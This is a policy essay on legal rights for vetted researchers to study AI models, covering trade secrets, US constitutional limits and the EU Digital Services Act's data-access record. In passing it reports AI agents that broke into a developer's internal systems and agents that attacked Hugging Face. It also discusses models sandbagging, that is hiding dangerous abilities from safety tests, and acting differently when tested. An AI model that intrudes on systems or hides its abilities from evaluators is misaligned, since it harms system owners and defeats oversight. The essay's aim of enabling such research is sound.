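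None of this shows how researchers vetted by a public body would behave, because neither the EU nor the US has such a vetting scheme for AI models.

### The warning from Cambridge Analytica

Companies that distrust academic access often have the Cambridge Analytica case in mind. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected Facebook data through a personality quiz. Around 300,000 people took part, but Facebook's rules then also let apps collect data about users' friends, and the company later estimated that the case might have affected up to 87 million people. Kogan's private firm passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook found out in 2015 and accepted assurances that the recipients had deleted the data. The public did not learn the full story until 2018.

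Kogan had not gone through a vetting scheme for researchers. The quiz used an interface open to app developers in general, so the case does not show that vetting fails. But it shows that an academic post is weak evidence that someone will use data only for research, and that a ban on sharing achieves little when the recipient has a copy and nobody checks what happens to it. A statute should therefore let an independent body inspect how researchers store what they receive.

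The comparison is closest for records of real chatbot conversations, which contain personal information just as Facebook profiles do. It is weaker for a team that fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers and takes away only test scores. But when Facebook restricted its data interfaces in 2018, academics who had done nothing wrong lost access too. One bad leak under an AI access right could likewise lead to uninvolved researchers losing access, whatever kind of work they do.

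### How secure are the developers themselves?

An academic scheme would add to risks that developers already face. Two cases from October 2026, neither involving outside researchers, illustrate these risks.

The security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's internal business systems through flaws in third-party software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages in less than 12 hours, according to Tangermann (*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the intrusion reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, that its monitoring had detected some of the activity, and that it cut off access on the day Cathedral reported it. It also said that the model weights, source code and users' conversations were safe, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the national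 security implications of its findings (Crónica Viva, *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos*, 2026).

The other case involves an insider, an OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested on 9 October and accuses of hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed confidential research. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the device on 30 September, but that the engineer was allegedly able to enter the room again five days later. OpenAI saw no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The investigation was still under way in mid-October.

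These cases show that information can be at risk before any academic sees it. They also give developers a reason to be careful about whom they connect to. A university that stored a developer's internal records would pose the same kind of risk as another outside supplier, because its software could have flaws and its staff could make mistakes. Access to a model through the developer's interface would not spread confidential documents, so it should be easier to justify on security grounds than access to internal records.

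### What safer access allows and prevents

The strictest safeguard is to make researchers work in a supervised room. Charnock and colleagues list escorts, on-site document rooms and staff screening among the precautions that other industries routinely use. METR has done useful work on developers' premises, including its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. But this arrangement would exclude teams that could not afford weeks in San Francisco, including any that wanted to repeat work done there. The developer might also be able to watch the tests. A public body could run the rooms instead, ideally in several cities.

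OpenMined, a non-profit, built a system that lets researchers run queries remotely. They submit code, the owner approves and runs it, and the researchers receive only the results. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, by Kendrea Beers and Helen Toner, describes a 2023 pilot with the French video platform Dailymotion. The company supplied mock data so that researchers could write their code, then let the code run on real records of which videos its algorithm recommended. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Because they never saw the real data, the project did not need an extensive legal review.

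Letting researchers submit code and receive only totals suits a precise question but makes exploration difficult. METR read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's agents to work out why they had attacked Hugging Face, and a system that returned only totals would have hidden that reasoning. The owner also sees the code, and so learns exactly what the researchers are testing.

Secure hardware can also hide some of the test from the developer. The test runs in an enclave, an isolated part of a processor that encrypts what it holds and can prove which program it ran. Beers and Toner report a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, used an enclave to test a model that Anthropic supplied on biology questions. Anthropic could see the code but not the questions, and the institute could not see the model's weights. The evaluation took less than two hours.

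However, the model was GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and both it and the questions were already public. The trial therefore tested the procedure without putting any real secrets at risk. Beers and Toner thought that only engineering work remained before the method could handle the largest models, but that work is considerable:

- Charnock and colleagues point out that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools need to become more efficient.
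- *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that enclaves make models harder to train and debug, which could affect researchers who need fine-tuning. It describes methods that rely on cryptography alone as still inefficient for large language models.
- *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that a finished system must protect every stage, from the prompt to the delivery of the answer, as well as the weights in memory.

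Some plans to protect weights could make outside research harder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft rules meant to let developers withstand the most capable state attackers by 2028 or 2029. The weights of the most sensitive models would stay in isolated systems that run only tested and signed code, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. That limit is promising for academic access because test scores are far smaller than weights, but it could prevent researchers from exporting large sets of activations.

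The rest of the draft would be harder for academics. The protected network would have no outside connection, so they would have to work at an approved site. They also could not run new code until someone had tested and signed it. Incoming data would be screened for attempts to defeat the model's safeguards, which red teams need to bring in. Developers would apply these rules only to models above certain capability thresholds, so a statute could still offer remote access to less dangerous ones.

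Thiergart and colleagues also propose five tiers of background checks, ranging from basic screening to interviews with the person and their references. Even someone in the top tier could not work alone in the most sensitive areas. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help. The checks would place a heavy burden on universities. Doctoral students, foreign researchers and investigative journalists might wait months for clearance or never get it, and without them, a narrower range of questions would be studied. Checks also cannot predict what a person will do years later.

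It makes sense to reserve the strictest checks for the most dangerous access. A team studying a model's answers about elections needs little more than an account, while one that wants a helpful-only model with advanced hacking skills should expect close supervision. But a tiered scheme could leave gaps in research on sandbagging. In the contest at the UK AI Security Institute, training a model on one test did not reveal the ability it was hiding on another. A team allowed to fine-tune only on harmless subjects could therefore miss the hidden abilities that matter most, such as skill in cyberattacks.

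Such a team would need access to the higher tier, and someone would have to be able to check how the team used the model. If the developer kept the logs, it could follow the tests as they happened. An independent body could instead keep the logs and open them only when there were signs of misuse, so the developer could protect its model without watching the research.

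## Trade secrets and the freedom to publish

Researchers may learn things that rivals would like to know even without a copy of a model's weights, and they usually want to publish what they find. Developers can object that publication would reveal their trade secrets. This objection is strong when the findings describe certain parts of a model, but much weaker when they show only that the model misbehaves.

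### Which parts of a model are trade secrets?

Margoni and King (2026) explain in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that, under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. US federal law similarly requires that the owner take reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that the information have economic value because others do not know it. In both systems, people may generally work out a secret by testing a product they obtained honestly.

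The weights of a closed model are the clearest case of a trade secret, because they are valuable and developers guard them closely. The EU definition does not require that humans make the information, though Margoni and King cite a view that trade-secret law presupposes this. That view could raise doubts about weights, which a computer calculates.

The case for treating training data as a trade secret is more mixed. Margoni and King doubt that large collections of public web pages qualify, since anyone in the field could gather them. A developer's instructions for selecting those pages might qualify, as might a private set of annotated medical images. Maienza notes in *Trade Secrets in the AI Era* that an AI system's competitive edge often comes from how the company trained it, so records of training methods could be especially sensitive.

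System instructions, the hidden text that guides a model's behavior in each conversation, may also qualify as trade secrets. But users sometimes get models to repeat them, and instructions that have spread widely online are no longer secret.

Internal test results are the hardest to classify. A record of failed training methods could save a rival months of work. The bare fact that a safeguard fails is less useful, and keeping it secret mainly protects the developer's reputation. US law protects information as a trade secret only if someone else could profit from it, so a claim to protect that fact looks weak. A developer might have a slightly stronger claim in the EU, where the directive on trade secrets also mentions harm to the owner's business interests.

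Companies have an incentive to claim too much information as trade secrets. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that calling a system's basic functions proprietary can obstruct the AI Act's transparency rules. European courts routinely reject blanket claims, such as the claim that "all company information" is secret, but only after someone brings a case.

Checking trade-secret claims one by one can also be a lot of work. The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) concerned an Oregon law under which drug companies report costs, profits and reasons for price rises to a state agency. By May 2020, the companies had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports. The agency can publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it, but had never done so. These figures do not show how many of the claims were justified.

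### Why telling an official is different from telling a scientist

Information remains a trade secret if its owner shares it with someone who must keep it confidential, but it permanently loses that status once published. Officials have legal duties of secrecy, and a US federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authorisation can go to prison. Scientists can also promise confidentiality, but the purpose of their work is to share what they find.

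A law can deal with this by separating what researchers see from what they report. The university team could read training records in confidence and then publish how far a model's score rose after fine-tuning. Readers would learn whether the model had a hidden ability without learning how to build the model.

Researchers also change jobs, and could take what they know about a developer's training methods to a competitor. EU Regulation 2026/1755 addresses a similar problem, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. A developer facing a fine can appoint outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to read the Commission's file without redactions. They may use the documents only for that case. If they take a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents.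 An access law could impose the same duty on researchers, although they would still remember what they had learned.

### Could Article 78 cover vetted researchers?

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else "involved in the application of this Regulation" to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and using their powers. They must keep that data secure and delete it once they no longer need it. The duty to protect trade secrets has exceptions, such as for exposing wrongdoing in the public interest.

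Trade-secret law would not prevent the EU from creating a right of access, because the directive permits disclosures that EU law requires. Similarly, Margoni and King argue that Article 78 limits what authorities can pass on but does not remove a developer's duty to disclose information to them.

However, a scientist pursuing an independent question is probably not "involved in the application" of the Act. *Recital 167* presents confidentiality as a way to build trust between authorities, which hardly describes independent research. The EU could add vetted researchers to the confidentiality article, which already covers private individuals whom the Commission appoints as experts.

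If researchers were added without any other change, the duty to delete data would make it harder for another team to check their work. Confidentiality also covers "information and data obtained in carrying out their tasks", which could include the researchers' own test results. They might then need to rely on an exception every time they published, and risk a lawsuit if they misjudged whether it applied. A better rule would let a public archive keep the data, and would state that a test result is not confidential merely because the access was confidential.

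The law would also have to specify who decides whether something is secret. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a company cited trade secrets when a person asked how it had assessed their credit. The EU's Court of Justice held that an authority or court, not the company, had to weigh the two sides' interests. Margoni and King want the same approach under the AI Act. The developer would have to justify its claim of secrecy, and an authority would decide, give reasons and disclose as much as possible.

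Their proposal concerns public summaries of training data. The person in the court case already had a right to an explanation under data protection law, whereas researchers have no equivalent right to study a model. The procedure used in the case would therefore be a good one for a future access law, but the case gives researchers no basis for demanding access today.

Regulation 2026/1755 already contains a version of this procedure for cases that may end in a fine. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy and describe what it has redacted. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds that disclosure matters more, the company has a week to object before the Commission can issue a reasoned decision. A similar timetable would stop a developer from delaying a scientific paper indefinitely.

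### Would compelled access take a developer's property?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as private property under this rule. Monsanto had given a federal agency data about its pesticides to get approval to sell them. The Court held that disclosing data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality, could be a taking. Congress changed the law in 1978, and the Court held that a company submitting data after that could not reasonably expect the old protection.

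A right of access would therefore be safer if it covered only models released after the law passed. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) makes a similar point about a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The law applies to models released since 2022, two years before the state enacted it, which could strengthen a developer's claim.

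Developers could also cite *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that requiring farms to admit union organisers was a physical taking, even though their access was limited to certain periods. A law requiring developers to admit researchers to their offices would look similar. The Court made an exception for government safety inspections, but a university team pursuing its own research questions might not qualify. Remote access through an interface is easier to defend, because nobody enters the developer's property and the company already sells a similar service to customers.

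The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied *Monsanto* to the Oregon law in August 2025. PhRMA, the drug companies' trade association, had argued that publishing a trade secret would always be a taking. The court weighed the economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action, and found that none of them supported that claim. Whether a particular publication was a taking would depend on the facts. Judge Bea, who dissented on another point, agreed with this result because Oregon had long allowed exceptions to secrecy in the public interest.

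PhRMA (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, emphasising that publication destroys a secret's value. This is a serious argument against a law that lets an official post secrets online, but it is much weaker against a law that requires researchers to keep genuine secrets confidential and publish only their findings, because the secrets would keep most of their value.

The dispute over California's training data law is the closest test for AI. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued in December 2025, calling its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that datasets could be trade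 secrets, but found xAI's claims too general. The company had not alleged that its own datasets were unusual. Developers challenging an access law would probably have to identify specific secrets too.

Even if a developer won a takings claim, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay compensation but would not necessarily block the law. The cost could still make a legislature hesitate.

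### Would it force developers to speak?

The First Amendment also limits laws that force people to speak. A developer would struggle to argue that letting a researcher run tests is speech, but it could more easily challenge a requirement to explain its safety decisions in writing. The outcome may depend on how strictly a court reviews the law, and courts usually give the government more room to regulate commercial speech, such as information about a product for sale.

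The Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's reporting rules as a regulation of commercial speech. The court added that a state burdens companies less by publishing information itself than by making them announce it. Judge Bea thought that explaining a pricing strategy was not commercial speech and would have struck that requirement down. PhRMA agrees, arguing that internal strategy describes neither the drug nor the terms of sale. An AI developer could make the same argument about minutes of a meeting on when to release a model, but it would be less convincing for tests of the model itself.

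xAI came closer to winning on speech than on property. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that the company would eventually succeed, partly because it was still unclear whether California's law demanded more than necessary. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from a free-speech organisation, supports California. It argues that courts should be more lenient towards laws that give the public accurate information about products.

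On 9 November, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and energy use. But it found that requiring them to report emissions elsewhere in their supply chains, and climate-related financial risks, probably violated the First Amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). By analogy, a duty to hand over existing test results may be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a duty to write about AI's risks to society.

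Sokhansanj notes that lawmakers can also reduce the legal risk by directing sensitive information to regulators and letting companies redact trade secrets from public disclosures. California's law on frontier models allows such redactions. An access law could similarly restrict confidential material to vetted researchers, but it would still need a rule for what they may publish.

### Who may review a paper before publication?

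Suppose a vetted team tests a model's safeguards against phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords. The model refuses 95% of harmful requests in English but only 40% in Swahili. Confidential training records suggest this is because the developer trained its filter on very few Swahili examples. The publication rule would determine how much of this the public learned.

| Rule | What the public would learn | When |
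|---|---|---|
| No review | The language, the refusal rates and the likely cause, plus the successful prompts if the team included them | When the team chose |
| Review for security only | The language, the refusal rates and the likely cause, but not the successful prompts | After a repair or a fixed deadline |
| Review for trade secrets only | The language and the refusal rates, possibly the prompts, but perhaps not the cause | After a decision on what was secret |
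| Developer's veto | Whatever the developer allowed, possibly nothing | When the developer agreed, if ever |

Without review, Swahili speakers would hear about the problem quickly, but so would scammers. A responsible team would warn the developer first and leave out the prompts, though the rule would not require either step.

A security review could give the developer time to repair a filter that fails in Swahili. Naming the language would help an attacker, but if the reviewer replaced "Swahili" with "some languages", a bank in Kenya would not know that its chatbot was affected. It would be reasonable to withhold the name for a few weeks, but not permanently, even if the developer never managed to repair the filter.

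A trade-secret review should not remove the refusal rates, because they describe how a product on the market behaves. The cause is harder to judge because it comes from confidential records. A reviewer could let the team write "very few Swahili examples" but remove the exact number and the design of the filter. If the reviewer removed the whole explanation, other researchers might not think to test Hausa or Amharic.

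With a veto, a conscientious developer could repair the filter and then approve the paper, but one worried about its sales could block its publication. Outsiders would then have no way of knowing that the study had taken place.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment show that developers may not need a veto to remove the most useful evidence. In *The Accountability Paradox*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) scored online platforms against the DSA's access rules and gave a lower mark for requiring company review before publication than for offering researchers nothing. They reason that a platform with no programme has failed to act, while one that insists on review has a policy it must reverse.

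It would be better for an independent body to review papers for security and trade secrets. The developer could comment, but researchers could publish if the body missed its deadline. The body could delay dangerous details and remove proven secrets, but it could not withhold the finding that a safeguard had failed. It would occasionally let through something a rival could use, but that seems acceptable in order to prevent companies from hiding faults in their products.

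Researchers would also need protection after publication. X, the social media company, sued two non-profits over the scraping of tweets to study hate speech. At an appeal hearing in October 2026, one judge doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information, and another questioned X's claim for damages under its contract, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. An access law should prevent developers from treating the publication of an approved paper as a breach of their terms of service. Otherwise, a developer could use its contract to exercise a veto that the legislature had refused it.

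## How the EU's right of access to platform data has worked

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest existing precedent for a right of access to AI models. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large" because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can use it to request data that the public can already see, or data that only the company holds. Requests for public data have led to a large fine and a court victory, although the data is often incomplete. No request for non-public data had been approved by mid-September 2026, more than ten months after applications opened.

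### How researchers apply for non-public data

Researchers do not send these requests to the company. They apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises online services in each EU country. The DSA became law in October 2022, but this part of it could not work until the Commission had written detailed rules, known as the delegated act. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) took effect on 29 October 2025. The procedure has six steps:

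1. **Application.** Researchers apply through an online portal, with a separate application for each platform. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge.
2. **Link to systemic risk.** The project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, or judge whether a platform's measures against them work. The DSA's list of these risks includes illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security and children. The researchers have to explain why they need each type of data and the period it covers.
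3. **The coordinator's check.** Researchers can apply through the coordinator in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. It has 80 working days.
4. **The platform's response.** If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request". The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it does not have the data or because sharing it would seriously endanger the service's security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the coordinator then has 15 days to decide.
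5. **Disputes.** The delegated act adds a mediation procedure. Platforms can also challenge a request in court, as the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* explains for Ireland.
6. **Access.** The platform provides the data by the means set out in the request, such as a database or an interface for automated queries. The coordinator can end the access if the researchers stop meeting the conditions.

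Much of this work falls on Ireland, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Coimisiún na Meán is Ireland's media regulator and its coordinator under the DSA.

### What happened to the first applications

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, and some concerned AI features. Four months later, they had still approved none, according to a conference speech by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, cited in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). By then, all 49 applications were more than 80 weekdays old. Coordinators often go through several rounds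 of questions with applicants, which may explain some of the delay.

The best account of a refusal is *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026), written by two of the applicants. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar asked for TikTok data about Romania's 2024 presidential election to study how people had made money from political content. The request included posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026.

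The application failed on five of seven criteria. For example, the team had not adequately justified the data and time periods, or explained in enough detail how it would publish results without exposing personal data. It also failed to prove that its members were university researchers, because its documents were not in an official language of Ireland. The team had applied through the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch administrative law to govern the request, but the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion.

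Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had applied before the regulators published detailed guidance, and had written the application like a grant proposal, although it was a legal request that a platform could challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also defend strict checks, since the data can expose weaknesses in European elections. But two of the three had taken part in an 18-month pilot on how to implement Article 40. If they could not complete the application correctly, a newcomer would probably struggle too.

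If no coordinator had approved an application by mid-September, no platform had yet had to answer a request, and the delays came from the authorities' checks and the applicants' paperwork. It is still unclear how often companies will ask for changes, how long mediation will take, or whether the data will be any good.

### The separate rule for public data

A different rule, Article 40(12), covers data that is "publicly accessible" on a platform, such as posts, view counts and comments. Since 2023, researchers have been able to use it by applying directly to the platform, which decides whether they qualify. They must still be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and study systemic risks, but they do not have to work for a research organisation, so campaign groups and freelance researchers can apply.

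This rule has a longer record, but the figures are incomplete. The DSA40 Collaboratory, a German project, tracks applications that researchers choose to report. In July 2026 it had 46, of which platforms had approved 20 and rejected 14, according to *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, a WIRED article republished by Too Long Didn't Read. TikTok had approved 11 of 13, while X, formerly Twitter, had rejected 11 of 23. The project's coordinator thinks the true rejection rate is higher. TikTok says it approved 130 applications from the EU in the second half of 2025, so the tracker must miss most applications.

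Researchers' accounts are mostly negative. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), which combined a survey with 19 interviews, found that researchers had significant difficulty getting social media data. According to the WIRED article, most platforms' application forms require very secure storage, such as a computer with no internet connection. Iamnitchi says most universities lack such storage.

### The fine against X

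In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. The reasons became public in January 2026, when a committee of the US House of Representatives released a partly redacted copy of the decision. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses the decision in detail. Marsh and Seiling both work for organisations that campaign for or help with data access, but most of their figures come from the Commission's investigation.

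In the first five months after the rule took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. It mentioned only three employees who handled applications, all part-time. It sometimes asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another. It also turned away researchers outside the EU, although the law requires only that the research concern risks in the EU.

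The Commission found that X unlawfully restricted research by charging for access. The data X offered researchers was equivalent to a commercial package that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month, so X could not easily argue that the data was too sensitive to share. The Commission also ruled that X could not use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping public data. AI researchers have been asking developers to grant this type of legal protection voluntarily.

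Enforcement has been slow. The Commission announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, and X appealed against the fine on 20 February 2026. On 16 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national coordinators had called the plan insufficient a month earlier, mainly because of how X proposed to audit its own changes. Even if X meets the January 2027 deadline, two and a half years will have passed since the preliminary findings. An AI developer that delayed this long could retire several generations of models before having to let anyone study them.

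In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok, like X, had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, DW reported. The Commission has also accepted commitments on data access from the shopping site AliExpress.

### Can researchers go to court themselves?

Researchers can sometimes get access through a national court instead of waiting for the Commission. On 17 February 2026, the Berlin Court of Appeal ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit, access to public data about Hungary's April election until 30 June, with no limit on queries. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, who work for DRI and the legal charity that supported it, explain the ruling in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (2026).

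The court held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves. It also rejected X's arguments that only individuals could be researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation. This could help civil-society groups that want access to AI models, because they would face the same objection. The court let DRI sue in Germany, where it is based, instead of Ireland, where lawsuits are expensive.

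Speed mattered as much as the legal arguments. In an earlier case about Germany's 2025 election, a Berlin court accepted that DRI could rely on the DSA but lifted an injunction against X because the matter was not urgent enough, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. DRI had waited too long to sue. In the Hungarian case, it set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. That ruling does not bind other German courts, and it covers only public data. Researchers who want non-public data still depend on a coordinator to make the request.

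### Access does not guarantee useful data

Researchers who are granted access may still receive data that poorly reflects what users see. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe an audit of Meta's and TikTok's research tools. They set up controlled accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded every post that Instagram and TikTok showed those accounts, and then searched for the same posts using the research tools.

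Instagram's tool left out 49.35% of the posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules. Political posts became unavailable at roughly twice the rate. TikTok's tool provided only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that TikTok's website sends to a user's browser. Many of the missing items showed how TikTok had treated a post, such as whether it had reduced the post's reach.

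These gaps bias research in the platforms' favour, because harmful posts are especially likely to disappear. Bekavac and Palmieri could measure the gaps only because they had collected their own data for comparison. AI researchers would need a similar check. If a developer gave them a special research version of its model, they should be able to send the same prompts to the public product and compare the answers.

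### What could researchers learn about ChatGPT?

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It was the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA). ChatGPT had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The DSA has no category for chatbots, and the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it answers questions, including by searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that come with designation, or it risks fines of up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

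The rule on public data may be of little help to researchers studying chatbots. A chatbot shows its answers only to the person who asked, so there is little public data to collect beyond the conversations that users choose to share. Researchers could argue that the answers are publicly accessible because anyone can ask the same question. If a court agreed, OpenAI might have to let eligible researchers collect answers automatically, even if its terms of service forbid it. But the DSA does not define "publicly accessible", and OpenAI could reply that an answer does not exist until someone asks for it.

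Non-public data could be much more valuable. A team studying elections might request anonymised records of what users asked about voting, which websites ChatGPT relied on and how often people reported an answer as wrong. Similar records from Bing Chat could have shown how many voters saw the false election dates it gave. OpenAI could still object on grounds of confidentiality, and the coordinator would want strong protection for users' privacy. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) predicts that many questions about the designation will remain open until the Commission starts supervising the service.

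### Why data about a service is not access to the model

Records of past conversations can't answer many safety questions, because those questions are about what a model could do. If the records showed that ChatGPT gave a weak answer to a question about hacking, the university team investigating sandbagging would want to know whether the model could have given a better one. To find out, the team would have to fine-tune the model and ask again.

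*Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and that platforms use this gap to offer only aggregated, predefined datasets. Researchers could use the same gap to argue that a model's weights are data, since they are numbers in a file. However, Article 40 separately lets authorities demand an explanation of how a platform's algorithms work and how the company tests them, but does not give researchers this power. This suggests that lawmakers did not expect researchers to examine the algorithms themselves.

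The designation covers ChatGPT as a service, not every model OpenAI makes. It would not obviously apply to a model OpenAI sells only to businesses, or to a prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Article 40 would not cover a small developer with a dangerous model if its service had fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

### Taking a request for activations through the same steps

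Suppose the EU adopted a copy of Article 40 for AI models, and the university team used it to request activations, the values a model computes as it processes a prompt. The team has written 10,000 prompts, half worded as exams and half as ordinary work. It wants to train a probe that detects when the model represents a prompt as a test.

| Step | What would happen | Does the DSA's rule carry over? |
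|---|---|---|
| Applicants | The team shows that it belongs to a university and has no commercial interest | Yes |
| Companies covered | The law has to decide which models it applies to | No. It needs a threshold based on a model's abilities or risks instead of its users |
| Link to systemic risk | The team argues that a model could hide dangerous hacking skills from safety tests | Yes, with the AI Act's definition of systemic risk |
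| Authority's check | An official decides whether the team needs activations and how many | The procedure does, but a media regulator may lack the expertise |
| Developer's response | The developer offers to run the probe on its own servers instead of handing over the activations | Mostly, but the excuse of not having the data needs to change |
| Means of access | The developer runs the model and records the activations | No. It needs rules on computing costs, old models and supervision |
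| Publication | The team reports how accurate the probe is and what it found | Yes, with a short delay for dangerous details |

The DSA's requirement that a request be necessary and proportionate would work surprisingly well for requests for a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text. Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that the model has 100 layers and that each produces 10,000 numbers for every token, the short piece of text a model processes at a time. At two bytes per number, that is 2 megabytes per token, so a request for all the activations from 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would produce 20 terabytes. The team could instead ask for the activations at the last token of each prompt, by which point the model has read the whole question. That would be 20 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop and would reveal much less about the model.

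The first new rule would have to cover information that a developer can reasonably produce, as well as information it already stores. Under the DSA, a platform can object that it does not have the data. An AI developer could truthfully make the same objection to almost any experiment, because activations do not exist until somebody runs the model.

Producing it costs money. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the team's 10 million tokens would cost $50, although the engineers who set up the recording would cost far more. Other projects, such as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, are much more expensive. Costs rarely vary this much when a platform shares existing records, so an AI law would need to require a computing budget in each application, which the authority could approve or reduce.

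The DSA's timetable could also give the developer time to replace the model before the team got access to it. If the team applied on 1 March 2027, the authority would have until about 21 June to decide. If the developer then asked for changes on the last possible day and the authority took its full 15 days to respond, any mediation would not begin until 21 July. A statute should require the developer to preserve the requested version from the day it learns of the application until the team has finished and others have had a chance to repeat the work. The authority would have to notify the developer earlier than the DSA requires, which would give the developer more time to object but also more time to prepare for the tests.

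Experiments are also harder to describe in advance than datasets. The probe might work on mathematics exams but fail on biology exams, and the team would want to write new prompts to find out why. Under a strict reading of the DSA's approach, the team would have to apply again and might wait another 80 working days. It would make more sense for the authority to approve a question, a type of access and a budget, and let the team choose its own tests within those limits. Someone, preferably an independent body rather than the developer, would then have to supervise the work as it happened.

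### The UK's power to create a similar right

Rules on computing and old models could go out of date quickly if written into a statute. The UK has a more flexible arrangement for online services under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets the government make regulations requiring these services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. The regulations, not the Act, would determine who qualifies and how to apply. Ofcom, the communications regulator, collected evidence on the options for a report to the government. This evidence included *Comments on Ofcom’s Call for Evidence on Researcher Access* (2025), a submission from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

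A minister can change regulations more easily than a parliament can amend a law, which would suit a technology that develops as fast as AI. But researchers cannot demand anything under the Act until a minister makes the regulations. Researchers also waited three years for the EU's delegated act, but the DSA at least obliged the Commission to write one. The UK power is also about online safety and the services that the Online Safety Act regulates, so it would probably help a team study how a chatbot treats children before it helped anyone examine a model's activations.

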